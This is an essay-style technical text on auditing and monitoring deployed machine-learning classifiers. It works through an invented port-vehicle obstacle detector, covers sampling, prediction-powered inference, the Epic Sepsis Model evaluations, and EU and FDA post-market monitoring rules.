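Better records help because they add information that the inputs don't contain. Without such information or an assumption, no method can work in general. Suppose the port vehicle records 1,000 images, of which 960 show ordinary obstacles and 40 show hoses. The classifier misses 43 of the ordinary obstacles and answers "clear" for every hose.

- In world A, vehicles may drive over hoses, so the classifier has made 43 errors, or 4.3%.
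- In world B, vehicles must stop for hoses, so it has made 83 errors, or 8.3%.

The images, scores and old reference data are identical in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 4.3% is right in world A but 4 points too low in world B. The best compromise, 6.3%, is wrong by 2 points in each. In general, if the true error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$, any estimate is wrong by at least $|e_A - e_B|/2$ in one of the worlds. More images don't help, because they would also be the same in both.

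The gap can be much larger. If a question has two possible answers, reversing every correct answer would reduce a model's accuracy from 95% to 5%. Nobody expects this to happen, but that expectation is an assumption about the world, because the unlabelled data cannot rule it out.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, therefore call the problem ill-posed when the new data can differ arbitrarily from the old. They list assumptions that researchers use to make it solvable, including label shift and covariate shift, which rules out one of the two worlds. Another assumption, sparse joint shift, allows the answers and a few features to change together, while the remaining features keep the same relation to those features and the answers.

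Their own method needs a weaker assumption, that a single model could do reasonably well on both the old and the new data. It reweights the labelled data so that the features and the model's predictions have the same distribution as in the new data, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. The error of the estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the remaining difference between the reweighted inputs and the new ones, which better matching can reduce. The second is the lowest combined error any single model could achieve on the old and the new data. No model can be right about hoses under both rules, so if 4% of the images show hoses, this term is at least 4 percentage points. Reweighting can't reduce it, and nobody can calculate it without labels from the new conditions.

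Such a change may have affected the churn model in week 8, when its performance fell sharply. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, and performance would have fallen even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues' estimate did not show the drop, and they have not established its cause. A company running this model would have learned of the drop only when the correct answers arrived, 37 days after the predictions.

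## Measuring performance after release and revising the estimate

Unlike the music service, the port doesn't eventually find out which predictions were right, because nobody records an obstacle that a vehicle overlooked but didn't hit. The engineers have to collect the correct answers themselves, and they can't afford to label every image. A small sample is enough to estimate performance if they know how likely each image was to be selected. All port figures below are invented.

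### Shadow running and staged release

Before a new version of a component takes over, engineers can run it in *shadow*, recording its answers to live inputs while the old version keeps control. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering shadow deployment as one form of evidence for medical devices that use generative AI, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

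Comparing two versions of a classifier takes few labels, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose two versions of the port's classifier disagree on 300 of 100,000 images, and labellers find an obstacle in 140 of the 300. The new version recognised 110 of these and the old one 30, so the new version missed 80 fewer obstacles. The comparison doesn't give either version's miss rate, because it leaves out obstacles that both missed.

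A shadow run also can't show what situations the new version would create by its own driving, since the old version is still in control. To observe those, the port needs a staged release, starting with one vehicle. At 20 obstacles a day, the vehicle meets 400 in 20 days. If it never fails to stop, the $3/b$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate, which is 7.5 times the port's limit of one in 1,000. An early stage can therefore expose a bad version, but it has too few encounters to show that a version meets the limit.

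### The port's random audit

In a random audit, engineers select inputs at random from ordinary operation, and people who can't see the model's answers label them. The engineers have to sample from all images, because recordings in which the vehicle braked would leave out most of the obstacles that the classifier overlooked. If one image in 50 contains an obstacle, finding 400 obstacles requires labeling about 20,000 images, which takes about 28 hours at five seconds per image.

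Suppose the classifier missed 30 of 400 randomly chosen obstacles, or 7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5.3% to 10.5%. The forecast from the reweighted test results was 4.5%, and the label-free estimate from the classifier's confidence was 3.5%. If the true rate were 4.5%, only about one audit in 200 would find 30 or more misses. Allowing for the forecast's own margin of error, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so the classifier is probably doing worse than predicted.

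The audit also shows why the label-free estimate was too low. The estimate equated the number of misses with the number of low-confidence answers, which is only 14 out of 400 (3.5%). Even if the classifier missed all 14 of those obstacles, it missed at least 16 others with higher confidence, and monitoring its confidence would not have revealed them.

Until the engineers know why the audit and the forecast differ, they should use the audit's estimate of 7.5% and its interval. Averaging the two, weighted by precision, gives 4.8%, because the forecast rests on far more images. But that average is valid only if both measure the same thing, and the audit is evidence that they don't.

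### What to check next

Fog is an obvious suspect, because the original test contained none. If 5% of obstacles appear in fog and the miss rate elsewhere is still 4.5%, the clear conditions contribute 4.3 percentage points. Fog has to supply the other 3.2, so the classifier must miss about 65% of obstacles in fog. Another possibility is that nights in the port are harder than nights in the test. The two explanations predict different patterns in the 400 images:

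| Condition | Obstacles in the audit | Misses if fog explains the excess | Misses if harder nights explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 190 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear night | 190 | 15 | 27 |
| Fog | 20 | 13 | 1 |

The engineers already have the labels, so they can check this in an afternoon. I would put the checks in this order, cheapest first:

1. Have a second person label the 30 misses and a sample of the successes again.
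2. Compare the hash of the weights, the stopping threshold and the camera settings with those from the original test.
3. Count the misses by weather, time of day, terminal and vehicle.
4. Label more images from whichever condition looks worst.

The fourth step matters because the audit contains so few foggy images. If the classifier missed 13 of 20 obstacles in fog, the 95% interval for its miss rate there is 43% to 82%.

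Until the engineers have found the cause, the operator should keep the vehicles parked in fog and limit them to walking pace at night. If the vehicles also carry the radar that misses 2% of obstacles, and the two sensors fail independently, the pair misses 0.15% of obstacles at the new rate. Both that figure and the 0.11% at the low end of the interval exceed the limit of one in 1,000. The rate would be higher still if the sensors tended to miss the same obstacles.

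After auditing the deployed system, a team can revise its estimate one condition at a time. If the audit finds 15 misses in 190 obstacles on clear nights, that is close to the original rate of 80 in 1,000, so the team can pool the two sets of data. For fog, it has only the new images.

### Audits weighted towards doubtful cases

A random audit spends most of its labels on images of empty tarmac. The engineers could instead label a larger share of the images on which the classifier was unsure. They then have to correct for the extra attention by dividing each miss by the probability $\pi_i$ that its image entered the audit:

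$$\text{estimated misses}=\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the classifier overlooked an obstacle in audited image $i$, and 0 otherwise. This is importance weighting again, but the engineers chose the probabilities, so they don't have to estimate them.

Suppose the classifier answered "clear" on 100,000 images, and 4,000 of those answers were doubtful:

| Answers | Number | Share audited | Misses found | Estimated misses |
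|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 4,000 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Confident | 96,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 | 50 |

The estimate is 150 misses, or 0.15% of the answers. Without the correction, the 51 misses in 3,920 audited images would give an estimate of 1.3%, nearly nine times as high.

One miss among the confident answers accounts for a third of the estimate. If the audit had found two, the total would have been 200. The standard error is about 50 misses, compared with about 62 for a random audit of the same size, so the weighting has improved precision only a little. The engineers could lower the standard error to about 43 by labelling about 870 doubtful and 3,050 confident answers instead. If they labelled no confident answers, no correction could recover the misses among those answers.

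### Prediction-powered inference

Engineers can also let another model do most of the labelling and use people to measure its mistakes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for a mean:

$$\hat\theta=\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}}+\left(\bar Z-\lambda\,\bar g_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

$\bar Z$ is the average of the correct labels that people supplied for a small sample. $\bar g_{\text{labelled}}$ is the average of the model's predictions for that sample, and $\bar g_{\text{unlabelled}}$ is the average of its predictions for the many unlabelled cases. The term in brackets corrects the predictions by their average error on the labelled cases. $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on predictions. When $\lambda$ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are biased.

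Suppose the port has a larger model that is too slow to run on a vehicle but can process recordings overnight. It flags images in which it detects an obstacle that the vehicle's classifier did not detect. In the 20,000 audited images, people found 30 misses by the classifier. The larger model flagged 40 of these images, of which 27 were real misses. It also flagged 420 of another 200,000 images that nobody has labelled.

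| Method | Estimated misses per image | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.15% | ±0.054 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=1$ | 0.16% | ±0.044 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda=0.61$ | 0.16% | ±0.036 points |

Matching the last row with human labels alone would take about 45,000 images instead of 20,000. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.61 minimises the variance here. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) chooses $\lambda$ automatically by minimising the variance, and concludes that this is essentially never worse than using the labels alone or the original method.

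If the engineers relied on the large model alone, they would report 0.21%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested that approach on several real datasets, and in every case the resulting interval did not contain the true value. In an application to galaxy images, the corrected method also needed fewer than half as many labels as the classical method to reach the same conclusion.

The saving depends on how accurate the large model's predictions are, so a port needs a rough estimate of that accuracy before it plans an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels required. According to the paper, people who treat predictions as true labels when planning a study will collect too few labels.

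The labelled images also have to come from the same period and conditions as the unlabelled ones. If the engineers labelled only summer images, the correction would account only for the large model's mistakes in summer, and the estimate for winter could be badly wrong.

### When the system's own actions change the labels

People can tell whether an image shows an obstacle no matter what the vehicle did next, but it is harder to judge whether the vehicle needed to brake. If it brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one, or the tarmac may have been empty. Counting every safe outcome as a correct decision hides false alarms. It is worse to treat all braking without a collision as a false alarm, because a model retrained on those labels would learn not to brake.

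Salako and Muhammad set out a procedure for this problem, using their monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes:

1. Log every decision with its inputs, the software version and the driving conditions.
2. Fix a rule for the correct answer that doesn't depend on the monitor's own score. Intervening is correct only if the planned manoeuvre would have violated a stated safety condition.
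3. If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre and nothing else interfered, apply the rule to what happened next.
4. If it intervened, use the data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it.
5. Count false alarms and misses separately for each set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day.

In one invented example, 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions include two false alarms and two misses. Analysts can then use these counts to calculate a reliability bound.

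The fourth step is the weak one. In the paper's sample log, two successive interventions took place 23.1 and 22.4 metres from another object, with the gap closing at 7.5 and 7.3 metres per second. Both were about 3.1 seconds from contact, yet the log labels the first as necessary and the second as a false alarm. The data are synthetic, but real cases will be just as close, and their labels will depend on details of the reconstruction. Schwall and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had to model how other road users might have reacted if the vehicle had carried on.

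Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such simulations may not be definitive, and they don't model errors in the labels. Those errors matter a great deal because the log contains only four failures. If one judgement in 10,000 were wrong, about five of its labels would be wrong.

Medicine has the same problem. Suppose a hospital's model raises an alarm for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) without treatment. If the alarms lead to early antibiotics that prevent 10 of those cases, the hospital will record only 30 alarms as correct and underestimate the model's accuracy.

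### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, built a model that uses a patient's records to warn staff of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outsiders published a large test, according to MedCity News (2021). Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Here, the AUC is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it.

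In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's records. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The AUC was 0.63. (MedCity News reports this as 63% of patients classified correctly, which is a different measure.)

At the alert threshold they examined, the results were as follows:

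| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| With an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis with an alert | 843 (33% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis without an alert | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Sepsis with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

The last row comes closest to measuring what the model added, since doctors had already begun timely treatment for the other patients it detected. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients.

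Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The objection is fair for the alert counts, which depend on the threshold, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

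A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers used different labels. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. He considers Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. So a developer and a customer can both calculate an AUC correctly and still get results that differ by 0.13 or more.

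In a later Michigan study, published in 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUC depended heavily on when the scores were recorded. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model's inputs partly reflect what doctors do, so much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from doctors who already suspected it.

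In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues also found that results varied between hospitals, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. Epic had released a revised model in 2022, with a different definition of onset, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The studies by Wong, Lyons and Kamran all evaluated the original model, so they don't show how well the revised one works. A hospital that adopts the revised model still needs to test it on its own patients.

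Many hospitals don't run such tests. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals, in which 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked it for bias.

### What regulators require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to operate a documented monitoring system after sale. The monitoring system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's lifetime so that the provider can check whether the product still complies with the Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 72 sets no sample size, failure rate or audit schedule.

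The amendments of July 2026 postpone the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. They do not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the article as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products.

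That reading follows the text, but it leaves providers with little to monitor against, because neither the requirements they must check compliance with nor the rules that define a high-risk system apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists guidance on monitoring plans among the European Commission's remaining tasks. The official text on EUR-Lex sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for this guidance and makes the accompanying template voluntary, whereas the original Act had planned a binding one.

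If the port's vehicle counts as machinery, Article 72 doesn't apply to it directly, and the Commission has to write equivalent duties into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. This gives makers of older systems a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that would make the systems safer.

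Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if somebody died. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Engineers who retrain a classifier before the accident is reported could therefore break the law.

In the United States, the FDA has relied mainly on guidance, which isn't binding. Its January 2025 draft says that performance may degrade in use and that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor it (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). MedTech Dive reported that the agency's device centre intended to finalise the draft. In October 2026, the agency put AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

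To update a model, manufacturers can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA, which describes future changes and the performance the device must keep. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes within the plan then need no new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

The FDA is still seeking input on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper of August 2026 raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may also have to monitor the foundation model underneath their product,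 and stresses that the discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy. Such a trade would make sense only if the monitoring could detect failures quickly. The Epic model had spread to hundreds of hospitals before its failures were detected.

### Restricting, retraining or withdrawing a component

Neither regulator tells an operator how many misses should trigger a response, so operators have to set their own limits. They should do so before the first audit, when nobody has an awkward result to explain away. The limits depend on what a wrong decision costs. If an unnecessary action costs $C$ and failing to take a necessary one costs $H$, acting is cheaper on average when the probability $p$ that it is necessary satisfies

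$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose failing to act on a dangerous classifier would cost the port €200,000 on average. Parking the vehicles in fog for a month costs €5,000, so it is worth doing if the chance of danger is above 2.4%. Withdrawing every vehicle costs €150,000, and the chance has to be above 43%. (This assumes that either action would remove the danger.)

The same reasoning applies to the number of misses in a monthly audit of 400 obstacles:

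| Limit | Chance of a false alarm in a year if the true rate stays at 4.5% | Chance that one audit detects a true rate of 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 26 misses | 39% | 80% |
| 30 misses | 6% | 53% |

The lower limit suits a restriction, because the port can tolerate an unnecessary one every few years. The higher limit suits an expensive action, but a single audit would then overlook a real deterioration almost half the time. I would use these rules:

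- *Restrict* at 26 misses, or as soon as a vehicle meets a condition that nobody has tested. A wrong restriction costs some slow nights and idle hours in fog.
- *Retrain* only when the engineers have found a lasting cause that new training data can correct. A mistaken retraining costs labels and 240 to 2,190 further test encounters, and it can introduce new errors. If the real cause was a pipeline fault, it can also hide the fault.
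- *Withdraw* if the miss rate is still too high under the restrictions, or if it is above the limit and nobody can find the cause. A mistaken withdrawal costs the whole service and brings back the risks of whatever it had replaced.

A hospital that switched off Epic's model would have spared its staff thousands of alerts, but it would also have lost the warnings for those 183 patients. Whether switching it off would have been better depends on how many of those patients would have been treated sooner because of an alert, which the study could not measure.

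An authority can also force the decision. If it finds that a high-risk system breaks the AI Act, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days at most. The 240 further tests alone take 12 days, not counting retraining, so an operator without a restriction ready may have to withdraw the system.

Restrictions also need a rule for lifting them. A vehicle that stays parked in fog never produces the evidence needed to let it drive in fog again. The port can collect that evidence by having a person drive in fog while the classifier runs in shadow mode, then labelling the images from those trips.
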